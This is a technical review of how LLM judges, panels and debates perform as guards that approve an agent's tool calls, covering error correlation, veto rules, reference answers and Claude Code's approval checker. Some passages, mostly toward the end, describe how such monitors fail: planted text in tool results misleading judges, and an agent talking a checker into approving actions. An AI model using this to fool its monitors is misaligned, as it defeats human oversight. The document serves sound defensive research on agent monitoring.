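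The three recent models on RewardBench, which came from rival companies, had an error correlation of 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation was 0.42 for three Gemini models and 0.20 for five small open models. The errors of the rival companies' models were more correlated than those of the Gemini models, though the difference was barely significant.

Mistakes in the labels could explain part of this. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, but 3% of the labels are wrong. All three judges will usually disagree with a wrong label, so their measured error correlation will be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among their ten main judges. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so a few wrong labels accounted for only a small share of their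 measured errors. Wrong labels affect the correlation much more when judges make few errors of their own.

The inference questions have a similar problem, because the researchers deliberately included many that people disagreed about. Some of the panel's shared errors are therefore reasonable readings that fewer people chose. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

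Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. Five of the nine judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and all nine were worth 2.18. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that even 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes on the same three kinds of question.

Choosing members for variety helps a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the replaced models had mostly repeated the others' votes. They used the correct answers to choose the replacements, so a developer without labels couldn't use the same method directly. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small models to six strong ones raised the number of effective votes on RewardBench from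 1.88 to 3.83. Majority accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three-model panel.

In at least one study, a panel did outperform every one of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check labels for products in online shops. These judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes, so a panel can still be useful when its effective number of votes is small. The error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, a much clearer difference than Liu found.

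### Panels that judge agents

On tool calls, a panel did no better than its best member. *AgentJudgeBench* averaged the scores of six judges, which Verma and colleagues call a jury. On the hard plans without the answer key, the jury's scores were no closer to the scoring program's than GPT-5.4's alone, and the jury was only about a point ahead of the average judge. With the key, the jury's alignment was 82.5%, which also didn't exceed the top judge's.

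The jury's small lead over the average judge says nothing about the value of combining judges, because an average of scores can never do worse on this measure. If $p$ is the scoring program's score and $\ell_j$ is the score from judge $j$, then

$$\left|p - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |p - \ell_j|$$

Averaging helps only when some judges score too high and others too low. If the program gives a plan 0.5 and two judges give it 0 and 1, each judge is off by 0.5 but their average is right. If both give it 1, the average is also off by 0.5. Without the key, the six judges gave full marks to nearly everything, so most of their errors were in the same direction. The jury also averaged scores instead of voting on whether to run a call, so we can't tell from the result how many bad calls a vote would have stopped.

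Panels may be more useful for showing which verdicts to trust. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), five judges labelled 243 samples from agents' trajectories. Individually, they matched the reference label 63.0% to 74.1% of the time, but when all five agreed, their verdict matched it 97.7% of the time. On the 140 samples where only a majority agreed, even the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched it 60.7% of the time. At most 103 samples (42%) could have had a unanimous verdict, so a developer who accepted only unanimous verdicts would need a person to review more than half the samples. The reference labels had also gone through a calibration step, and if that step used the judges' votes, the 97.7% figure is too high.

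The models on a panel can also all judge tool use by a different standard from the people they replace. *Tool Calling Quality, pt 1* (2026), from Credal, which sells an agent platform, describes a council of three models with a fourth as chairman. The council matched human labels for tool use in only 48% of 450 agent sessions, mostly because it judged reasonable tool calls unnecessary.

### Majority or veto?

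A guard can require a unanimous vote instead of a majority. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) let a database query through only if every panel member called it correct. Six open models each wrote a query for each of 82 requests about an online shop, and every possible panel drawn from those six models judged all 492 queries. The researchers ran each query on ten test databases to check whether it was right. Database queries are a common kind of tool call, so this study is more relevant to guards than most panel studies.

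They found that small panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many correct ones, and that the choice of members mattered a lot. The drop in wrong queries follows partly from the rule that any member can veto a query, since adding a member can never let more queries through, wrong or correct. A panel should therefore be judged by how many correct queries it blocks for each wrong one it stops. Five of the models had written correct queries for almost every request, which left the panels few mistakes to catch.

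Liu's formula can roughly estimate the trade-off. Suppose each judge approves 20% of bad calls and blocks 10% of good ones, and the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5 on both kinds of call.

| Rule | Bad calls approved | Good calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Majority of three | 18.4% | 8.8% |
| All three must approve | 8.8% | 17.4% |

The majority vote changes little. The veto more than halves the number of bad calls that get through, but it also blocks about 7 more of every 100 good ones. A developer can also make a single judge stricter by raising the score it requires, which likewise reduces missed errors and adds false alarms. A panel with a veto is therefore worth using only if it blocks fewer good calls than a single judge that lets through equally few bad ones.

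The voting rule also affects whether the panel should include the agent's own model. Ullah and Serwadda measured panels with and without the model that wrote the query. If every member has a veto, adding that model as an extra member can't let through more bad calls, however lenient it is towards its own work, because the others can still reject them. In a majority vote, its approval can be the deciding vote that lets a bad call through.

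## Does letting the judges debate improve the verdict?

When a panel votes, a judge that spotted a problem counts for no more than one that missed it. In a debate, the judge that spotted the problem can try to persuade the others. However, a judge with a wrong but convincing reason can also persuade them.

### One call and two debates

Suppose the user wants to pick up a car in Perth and return it in Brisbane, but the agent proposes to book a car that has to be returned to Perth. Three models judge the proposed booking without seeing one another's verdicts. Judge B approves it because the car is the cheapest at Perth Airport. Judge C approves it because the vehicle ID matches one in the search results. Judge D rejects it because the car's listing allows returns only in Perth.

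A vote at this point would approve the booking two to one. In a debate, the surrounding program shows each judge the other two judges' verdicts and reasons, then prompts it to defend or revise its own verdict.

In one possible debate, B and C look up the listing that D mentioned, find the restriction and change their verdicts. All three now reject the call, so the debate has corrected a mistake that a vote would have made.

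In another, B replies that the agent's search had already excluded cars without a Brisbane return. This is false but plausible, and D withdraws its objection without checking. The judges approve the booking three to zero. A vote without debate would also have approved it, but the debate removed the two-to-one split that could have prompted the program to ask a person.

Debate does worse than voting when most of the judges start out right but change their minds during the debate. If B and C had both noticed the restriction and D had talked them out of their judgment, the debate would have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

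The program usually repeats the exchange for a few rounds, stops early if the judges agree, and otherwise takes the majority verdict. Some systems leave the decision to an arbiter, another model that reads the whole debate. An arbiter can side with one judge against the rest, but the verdict then depends on a single model again.

### Early results and a simpler explanation

Debate first looked promising in 2023, when Du and colleagues reported that several rounds of it improved models' reasoning and factual accuracy, and *ChatEval* used a team of model referees to evaluate generated text. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), which tests fact-checking by debate among copies of one model, points out that such results don't imply that debate helps when all the debaters are missing the same evidence.

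A debate also collects several answers, which can help even without discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of collecting answers from the effect of discussing them. Five copies of one small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the researchers took a majority vote either on the first answers or after two, three or five rounds of debate. They tried debates in which every copy saw all the others' answers, each saw only some of them, or a central copy combined them. The table shows average accuracy, using the best two-round debate for each model.

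| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote after five rounds of the same debate | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Voting did better than debate, even though a two-round debate needs 15 answers per question and a vote needs only 5. Many comparisons have this imbalance. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), for example, the standard debate makes nine model calls per question and self-consistency makes three, so a win for debate could come from the extra calls alone.

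The averages somewhat overstate voting's advantage over debate. Qwen's vote got 99% on simple arithmetic, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's voting and debate scores were nearly equal, averaging 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, voting still led by more than 2 points when arithmetic was excluded.

Only one of the seven benchmarks involved judging, and it gave a different result. The models had to say which of two chat replies people preferred. Llama matched the human choice 49.7% of the time with a vote and up to 54.0% after a debate. But random guessing would match about 50% of the time, so neither method produced a useful judge.

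The researchers repeated two of the benchmarks with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, and voting again matched or slightly beat every debate. They also gave copies of the 7B model different roles, such as doctor or programmer. With these roles, debate scored higher than voting on medical questions (84.2% to 82.4%) but lower on school maths (89.0% to 93.7%).

### Why exchanging answers may not raise accuracy

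Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent assigns a weight to each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight, and it adds one unit to an answer's weight each time it sees an agent give that answer.

Let $n$ be the agent's total weight and $p$ the share on the correct answer. After the agent has seen $m$ answers, $c$ of them correct, its new share is

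$$p' = \frac{np + c}{n + m}$$

If the agents are equally good, each answer an agent sees is also correct with probability $p$, so the expected value of $c$ is $mp$. The expected new share is then $(np+mp)/(n+m)$, which equals $p$. An agent with 6 of its 10 units on the correct answer that sees five answers can expect three of them to be correct, which would keep its share at $9/15$, or 60%. Five correct answers would raise its share to 73%, and a single correct answer would lower it to 47%. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

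The theorem concerns each agent's accuracy, not the accuracy of the group's vote. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If debate makes them all give the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Debate can therefore make the vote worse in this model, which fits the drop between two and five rounds.

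The argument applies to real judges only as far as its assumptions hold, and one of them is that the agents are equally good. Suppose one judge has 9 of its 10 units on the correct verdict, two others have 6 of 10, and each sees all three verdicts, including its own. On average 2.1 of the 3 verdicts are correct, so the strong judge falls from 90% to $11.1/13$, or 85%, and the weak ones rise from 60% to 62%. The average across the three judges stays at 70%, but a developer who could have used the strong judge alone gets less accurate verdicts by letting it debate.

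The more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore reasons. In the car rental debate, D's objection would carry the same weight whether or not it cited the listing. If agents do weigh reasons, accuracy should rise over the rounds when correct reasons persuade more often than fluent mistakes, and fall when they persuade less often.

Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the theory predicts, but the arithmetic results are hard to reconcile with that. A single Qwen answer was right 81% of the time, so if debate had merely made the copies agree, the vote's accuracy should have fallen from 99% to about 81%. After three rounds in which every copy saw all the others' answers, it had fallen to 67%. Reading the other answers seems to have made the copies worse at arithmetic.

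They also tried to push debate towards correct answers. When agents kept any correct answer they gave, average accuracy rose to 82% or more, but this requires the answer key. Two practical versions use the majority answer as a stand-in for the truth. In one, an agent that agrees with the majority keeps its answer, and in the other, each agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both beat ordinary debate, but their best average was 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% for voting. Both versions also make it harder for a correct minority to win, which was the main reason to hold a debate.

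### Three judges marking exam answers

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested debate among small open models that judged whether a student model's solution was correct, given the question and the reference answer. Three judges gave independent verdicts, then debated for up to five rounds. In each round, every judge criticised its own verdict and the others', and revised its own if necessary. The debate stopped when the judges agreed, and if they never did, the majority decided. Each set-up produced 64,824 verdicts on maths, science and general reasoning.

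Some debates used three different models. The others used three copies of one model at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.9, to get some variety.

| Judges in the debate | After debate | Strongest member alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 84.5% | 87.8% | −3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 83.9% | 86.0% | −2.1 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 87.8% | −0.8 |
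| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.9% | 87.6% | −0.7 |
| Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.0% | 79.9% | −1.9 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6% | 76.4% | −0.8 |
| Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B | 63.0% | 65.5% | −2.6 |

Every debate did worse than its strongest member. The two debates among different models still scored 1.0 and 1.3 points above the average of their members, roughly as expected if the weak judges gained and the strong one lost. For the copies, some of the drop may come from the higher temperatures, which could have made two of the three less accurate before the debate began.

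The study doesn't show that debate is worse than voting. Its voting panels reached up to 89.6%, but they used the five most accurate judges, none of which took part in a debate. A fair test would compare the debate's verdict with the majority of the same three judges' first verdicts.

Laddha and colleagues also examined cases where the copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first. In 35–40% of them, wrong arguments from the other judges led a judge that had been right to change its verdict. That alone doesn't show that debate did worse than a vote, because a vote would also have been wrong if the other two judges were both wrong at first. The comparison depends on how often debate overturned a correct majority and how often a correct minority persuaded the others.

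They suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss. The reference answer probably left the judges even less to discuss, since they mostly had to check whether two answers matched. A dispute about a tool call can involve the user's request, earlier results and the tool's description, so one judge has more to point out to another.

### When can a correct minority win?

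Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the questions into those where the first vote is right, those where it is wrong but at least one agent is right, and those where every agent is wrong. They call the middle share recoverable headroom. The gain from debate over the first vote is

$$G = H R + N I - V L$$

where $H$ is the headroom and $R$ the share of it that debate turns into correct answers, $N$ is the share of questions on which nobody was right at first and $I$ the share of those that debate gets right anyway, and $V$ is the share on which the vote was right and $L$ the share of those that debate spoils.

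Suppose the judges' vote is right on 80 of 100 questions. Of the 20 it gets wrong, a minority of judges is right on 12 and no judge is right on 8. If debate corrects half of the 12 and one of the 8, it gains 7 correct answers. If it also overturns 5% of the 80, it loses 4, for a net gain of 3. If it overturns 10%, it loses 8 and does worse than the vote. Because the vote is usually right, debate can correct a large share of its errors and still lower accuracy by overturning a small share of its correct answers.

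To win, a minority needs reasons that outweigh the majority's lead in numbers plus any initial leaning the model had towards the majority's answer. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much reasons weigh by keeping the candidate answers fixed and changing only what one agent read. On difficult science questions, a correct answer with its reasoning moved a mistaken agent about as much as two short messages that only supported the right answer. On a broader set of exam questions, it moved the agent more than three such messages did. A single well-argued answer could therefore overcome a lead of two to one.

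They then removed the stated answers from right and wrong explanations of equal length. With both models and both sets of questions, agents leaned more towards the right answer after reading the right explanation than after reading the wrong one. This is evidence against the assumption that agents only count answers. But it doesn't show that the truth has an advantage, because the same gap would appear if agents found right and wrong explanations equally persuasive.

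The debates themselves are better evidence. Four copies of a small model debated for five rounds, and the researchers compared their majority answer after the third round with a vote over 20 samples. The two methods produce roughly the same number of answers, although debaters also read one another's. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy averaged over eight sets of questions was 74.8% for debate and 71.6% for voting. With OLMo-3-7B, it was 60.1% for debate and 58.2% for voting.

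With Qwen, most of debate's advantage over voting came from 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by only 0.8 points. With OLMo, debate led by 2.4 points without the moral questions, but it did worse on both sets of maths problems. The comparison with voting comes from a single random seed, so these small leads are uncertain.

A separate control also suggests that the debate itself improved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues applied the same final decision step to the answers from each round. It raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% on the first answers, but accuracy reached 78.5% after three rounds of debate. In an earlier test, Qwen3-4B gained from debate while the older Qwen2.5-3B did not, so the models that Choi and colleagues used may partly explain why they found little or no improvement.

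Choosing agents with different strengths helped a little more. Zhao and colleagues made variants of each model by adding small random changes to its weights, then picked four that together covered as many practice questions as possible. Over five runs, debates among these variants beat debates among unmodified copies by 1.0 to 2.0 points.

Even so, debate missed most of the possible improvement. In one group of Qwen variants, at least one agent was initially right on 84.0% of questions, while the vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, the vote was right on 76.3%, but the share of questions with at least one correct agent had fallen to the same figure because agents had abandoned correct answers.

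### Giving the debaters roles

Some debates assign each model a job, such as finding faults. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) compared a free discussion among four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a much more elaborate procedure, in which one copy defined the problem, one proposed ideas, one challenged them and one combined them. The procedure permitted only 14 kinds of move. The 45 tasks required decisions on subjects such as software design and public policy, and a second Gemini model scored the results from 1 to 10.

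| Method | Mean score | Mean tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.84 | 3,809 |
| Voting | 8.78 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 21,249 |
| Structured deliberation | 8.24 | 237,565 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9,458 |

"Voting" here means that four copies wrote separate answers and a model picked the best one. Voting used more than three times as many tokens as free debate, the reverse of the imbalance in the comparison by Choi and colleagues. Free debate did especially badly on the ten software design tasks, with a mean score of 5.78. On the other 35 tasks it scored 8.31, compared with 8.66 for voting and 8.87 for one agent.

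Structured deliberation scored highest on five tasks that required combining partial information from several perspectives, at 9.56 compared with 9.25 for a single agent. On five routine tasks it scored 5.39, far below every other method. Roles and rules therefore seem to help when the participants have different things to contribute, but there were only five such tasks, and a model rated the quality of the written results, not whether a verdict was right.

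In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a critic argue that a chat reply was unsafe, a defender dispute this, and an arbiter decide. With the small model Qwen3-14B in all three roles, the verdicts agreed with human labels almost as well as those of a single GPT-4o judge (a kappa of 0.73 against 0.76), at 46% of the cost. The system also screened out refusals, cleaned up the replies and chose five safety aspects to discuss, so the result can't be attributed to the debate alone.

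### Debates about an agent's action

None of these experiments had models judge an agent's tool calls or trajectories, and only one compared debate with voting at a roughly equal budget.

| Study | What the models did | Comparison with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Answered questions, and chose between chat replies in one test | Yes, but debate used at least three times as many answers |
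| Laddha and colleagues | Marked exam answers against a reference | Only with stronger judges |
| Zhao and colleagues | Answered questions | Yes, with a similar number of answers |
| Prakash | Wrote proposals for open-ended tasks | Yes, but voting used over three times as many tokens |
| Lin and colleagues | Judged the safety of chat replies | No reported comparison |

Whether debate would help a guard depends on which side tends to win when the judges disagree. Take the three judges used earlier to illustrate Liu's formula, with 20% errors each and a correlation of 0.5. Their first verdicts would split as follows:

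| First verdicts | Share of calls | Result of a vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 67.2% | Right |
| Two right, one wrong | 14.4% | Right |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | Wrong |
| All three wrong | 8.8% | Wrong |

If the judges debate only when they disagree, debate can change the verdict on 24% of calls. On those calls, the majority is right one and a half times as often as the lone dissenter. Debate therefore beats voting only if the dissenter is more than one and a half times as likely to change the verdict when it is right as when it is wrong. If the dissenter changes the verdict 40% of the time when right and 20% when wrong, accuracy rises from 81.6% with voting to about 82.6%. If it changes the verdict 30% of the time either way, accuracy falls to about 80.2%.

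Debate may work better for tool calls than for exam answers, because judges can often check a reason against the record. D's objection to the booking refers to a specific line in the listing, and B's false reply refers to a search whose arguments are also in the record. A developer could require each judge to quote the line it relies on and have the program confirm that the line exists, which would make it harder for an invented reason to win. This is a guess that still needs to be tested on disputed calls.

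A developer who tries debate should save each judge's verdict from before the debate. The developer can then see what a vote would have decided, and count how often debate changed a wrong majority verdict to a correct one and how often it did the reverse. The program can also send an action to a person for review if the judges disagreed at first, even if they all agree by the end.

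## Does what the judge sees matter more than which model it is?

Adding judges or letting them debate can't help much if the program has left the decisive fact out of every judge's input. Ma and colleagues studied judges of tool-call arguments and found that when the input often lacked that fact, supplying it improved a small judge's accuracy more than switching to a larger judge did. When nothing was missing, switching to the larger judge made more difference.

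### A correct call that four judges rejected

In the car rental example, the correct vehicle ID appears at character 2,946 of the 8,560-character rental search result. Ma and colleagues gave their judges only the first 1,000 characters of each result. Developers often shorten results similarly to keep an agent's input manageable, and OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes a function that trims long, older results.

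All four judges in the example scored the ID below 0.5, so a guard with that threshold would have blocked a correct call. The judges couldn't confirm the ID from what they had, so the error lies mostly in the program that shortened the result.

Ma and colleagues sort argument values into five kinds by matching their text against the record. In the car rental, they might look like this:

| Kind of value | Example |
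|---|---|
| Visible in the judge's input | The name of the pickup airport, copied from the user's request |
| Only in the full record | The vehicle ID, which the program cut from the search result |
| Same value in another format | "5 June" in the request, "2026-06-05" in the call |
| Default | A currency that the user never mentioned, taken from the tool's description |
| No matching source | A return date that the agent worked out from "three days" |

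To compare judges that use different scales, they set each judge's threshold so that it accepts 80% of all correct values. If $A(k)$ is the share of correct values of kind $k$ that the judge then accepts, the derivation gap for that kind is

$$\text{gap}(k) = A(\text{visible}) - A(k)$$

They measured the gap for seven judges: five general-purpose open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and two models (CLM and Jev) that return only probabilities. FC-RewardBench consists of single requests with nothing cut from the input. ComplexFuncBench has multi-step tasks with long tool results, and FinTrace has financial queries. The table shows the gap for the main hard-to-check kind in each benchmark.

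| Benchmark | Kind of value | Gap across the seven judges | Gap for Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-RewardBench | Default | 14.4–50.5 points | 36.0 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Only in the full record | 56.0–80.5 points | 57.1 |
| FinTrace | No matching source | 23.3–32.5 points | 31.7 |

On FC-RewardBench, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 86.6% of the correct visible values but only 50.5% of the correct defaults, although its input stated each default. A larger model didn't reliably narrow the gap in acceptance between visible values and the others. From the 4-billion to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap fell by 20 points for values found only in the full record but rose by 15 points for defaults.

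In the first two rows, the hard-to-check values were correct about as often as the visible ones (77% against 75%, and 83% against 82%), so accuracy doesn't explain why the judge distrusted them more. In FinTrace, only 45% of the values without a source were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones, so some of the judge's greater distrust there was reasonable.

### What happens when only a wrong value is visible?

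A judge that can't see the evidence should be unsure. To test this, Ma and colleagues took 257 requests and, in each, moved one value from the user's message into the result of an earlier tool call. The result listed eight entries, and the request identified the correct entry by an attribute. In one version, the correct entry came second, where the judge could see it. In the other, it came last, after the point where the result was cut off, while a wrong entry remained visible.

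When the four judges could see the correct entry, their AUROC was 91.9 to 99.9 on a scale of 100. When it was hidden, AUROC fell to between 39.8 and 49.0, slightly worse than guessing. When the hidden correct value was compared only with the visible wrong value, AUROC was 26.7 to 39.9, so the judges usually scored the wrong value higher. The published figures imply an AUROC of about 58 to 70 against wrong values that appeared nowhere in the record. The judges could therefore still tell right from wrong a little when they could see neither value, and the visible wrong value misled them.

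Showing three of these judges the full record brought their AUROC back to at least 98.4. On ComplexFuncBench, it also removed most of the gap for values that the program had cut. But it didn't help with values that have no matching source, and Qwen3-8B became 13.8 points worse at judging those, so its overall AUROC on that benchmark barely changed, from 66.8 with the shortened record to 66.9 with the full one.

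### Writing down the answer first

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose DeRef, which adds a step before the judgment. A model reads the full record and the tool's description, but not the proposed value. It writes what each argument should be and where that value comes from, or writes that the record doesn't determine it. The program then adds this reference to the judge's usual shortened input.

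The reference for the car rental gives the ID as 657356933 and the search result as its source. With this reference, all four judges accept the call. References raised AUROC to between 98.4 and 99.6 on the 257 requests with a hidden source.

The next table compares the effect of a reference with the effect of a larger judge.

| AUROC | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-8B with reference | Qwen3.8-27B with reference |
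|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-RewardBench | 78.8 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 66.8 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 95.1 |
| FinTrace | 85.2 | 89.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

On ComplexFuncBench, giving the judge a reference added about 16 points for either model, and switching to the larger model added 12. On FC-RewardBench, where the input was complete, switching to the larger model added 13 points, while the reference added 11 for the small judge and only 1.4 for the large one. The comparison makes the small judge look better than it is, though, because the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote all the references, so using them still requires running the larger model on the record.

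An incorrect reference can also mislead judges. One request asked for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, and the reference correctly gave 17:00. When Ma and colleagues changed only that time to 15:00, all four judges rejected 17:00 and accepted 15:00, even though the reference still quoted the user's "5 in the afternoon". Complete reversals like this were rare (14 of 749 cases), but on the two benchmarks with real models' mistakes, changing the reference value lowered every judge's acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points. A guard that uses references therefore inherits many of the reference writer's mistakes. An attacker could exploit this by planting misleading text in a tool result.

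A reference, like a call written by a second model, can cause false alarms when an argument has several acceptable values. The benchmarks accept only one answer per argument, so their scores don't reflect these false alarms.

### Does the reference have to come from a different model?

Qwen3.8-27B wrote the references and also served as one of the judges, so its results show how much a model can gain without help from any other. These are its AUROCs on ComplexFuncBench:

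| What Qwen3.8-27B did | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Judged from the shortened record | 78.9 |
| Judged from the full record | 85.5 |
| Judged from the full record after reasoning | 90.3 |
| Judged from the shortened record and a reference it wrote after seeing the proposed value | 94.2 |
| Judged from the shortened record and a reference it wrote without seeing the proposed value | 95.1 |
| Judged from the full record and the same reference | 96.0 |

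The model gained 17 points with no change to its weights. Most of the gain came from reading the full record and working out the value in a separate step. Hiding the proposal added 0.9 points here, 1.9 on FC-RewardBench and almost nothing on FinTrace.

For a guard with a fixed threshold, hiding the proposal from the reference writer mattered more than the choice of model. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted 18.4% of wrong values on ComplexFuncBench when the writer had seen the proposal and 8.6% when it hadn't. The writer sometimes adopted a wrong value it had seen, naming it as the expected value in 6.6% of cases, compared with 1.1% when the value was hidden.

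So a judge can benefit from a second reading even with the same weights. It is still unclear whether different weights would add to that benefit. When Qwen3-8B wrote the references instead, the larger judge's AUROC fell from 95.1 to 88.6, but Qwen3-8B is a weaker model from the same family. A fair test would use an equally capable model from another developer.

These results also don't show that an agent can safely check itself in this way, because the wrong calls on ComplexFuncBench came from 30 different models. On FC-RewardBench, Qwen3.8-27B reproduced 8.2% of the wrong values without having seen them. That share would probably be higher if the model writing the reference had also made the call, because neither hiding the proposal nor judging in a new context corrects a misunderstanding that the model has both times.

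### When an answer key doesn't help

In the *AgentJudgeBench* ablations, which changed one part of the set-up at a time, adding a reference answer key did not help every judge. On plans by the four open agents, it raised QwQ-32B's average alignment by 3.5 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues attribute the drops to over-anchoring, in which a judge marks down any plan that departs from the key, even if it would work equally well.

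The drops may be partly due to how alignment is measured. They are concentrated on easy requests, where the key lowered Gemini's alignment by about 6 points on average, compared with less than 1 on hard ones. The key raised GPT-5.4's alignment by about 1 point on hard requests. Agents make few mistakes on easy requests, so a judge that gives everything full marks already has high alignment there. A key that makes the judge stricter can then lower its alignment without making it worse at finding mistakes.

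Verma and colleagues also tried a key taken from an unrelated record. On Llama-3.3-70B's hard plans, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either key and 84.6% without one. They take this as proof of pure anchoring, but a judge that followed an unrelated key would reject almost every tool in the plan. Its alignment would then fall to roughly 15%, because these plans earn an average score of 84.5%. It seems more likely that having any key made Gemini stricter. The figure for the correct key is also uncertain, because the main results give 82.2% for the same combination.

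The judges in Ma and colleagues' study did follow altered references. The difference may be that an alarm time two hours off looks plausible, whereas a key for a different task is easy to recognise as irrelevant.

### Prompt wording, reasoning and temperature

The wording of the judge's prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of judge. Verma and colleagues compared a detailed rubric, which explained how to score each of the four metrics, with a free-form prompt. Both included the answer key. The rubric raised Qwen3-32B's alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points on plans by Llama-3.3-70B. When QwQ-32B judged plans by SmolLM3-3B, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. A developer would have to test a rubric on the agent being judged.

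Changing the default score from 1 to 0.5 also had a large effect for weak agents. On SmolLM3-3B's hard plans, without the key, it raised the six judges' average alignment from 70.6% to 76.2%. That gain is larger than the 4.3-point gap between the best and worst judges on those plans under the original prompt.

Switching reasoning on or off in QwQ-32B had almost no effect in *AgentJudgeBench*, changing alignment by at most 0.3 points in any of 24 comparisons. Temperature had just as little effect in a second pairing of judge and agent, with a spread of at most 0.25 points.

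Ma and colleagues got a different result on ComplexFuncBench. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's AUROC by 4.8 points when the judge had the full record, but lowered it by 1.3 points when the judge also had a reference. These results are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a judge find or work out a value in a long record. The judges in *AgentJudgeBench* checked only argument names and saw no tool results, so they had no such value to find.

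### Judges that can look for themselves

Even a full record can leave out the fact a judge needs, such as whether the agent really formatted a spreadsheet. *AJ-Bench* lets judges open the file and check. The benchmark has 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web search, files and databases, and office programs. For all but the web search tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the judge inspect it with tools.

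The table shows average F1 for two models with and without tools, and for the best model without them.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (low reasoning effort) | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Tools raised each model's F1 score by about 13 points. *AJ-Bench* concludes that judges with tools beat the best judges without them. This was true of DeepSeek, but GPT-5-mini beat them only at medium reasoning effort, and by less than a point. The choice of model also mattered a lot, since the 13 models without tools scored from 53.5 to 75.1. Some of these scores are very low, given that a judge that passed every run would score 67 if half the runs had succeeded.

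The benefit depended on the task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on slide presentations but only 2 on one set of database tasks. More reasoning didn't consistently help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, while DeepSeek did about equally well with and without reasoning. Allowing more rounds of inspection helped, especially when few rounds had been allowed.

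Tools should matter less where there is little to look up. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used benchmarks of people's preferences to compare five judges that carry out their own checks, and the improvements were uneven.

A guard can't use this method in full because the effects of a call don't exist until it runs. It could still look up facts beforehand, such as whether a car's listing allows returns in Brisbane. The developer would have to restrict the guard to read-only tools.

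### What the approval check in Claude Code sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests and often stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system) checks the riskier actions instead. Reading files and editing code within the project don't require a check.

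The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the checker into approving an action. It also removes tool results, because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A separate system scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

When Anthropic also gave the checker the explanations and tool results, it did worse on a set of real risky actions. When given only the tool calls, the checker caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

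This filter has the problem that Ma and colleagues describe. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, nothing in the checker's input shows whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic considers this an acceptable tradeoff for protection against planted instructions. The filter would work badly for a car rental agent, because most of the IDs that agent uses come from tool results.

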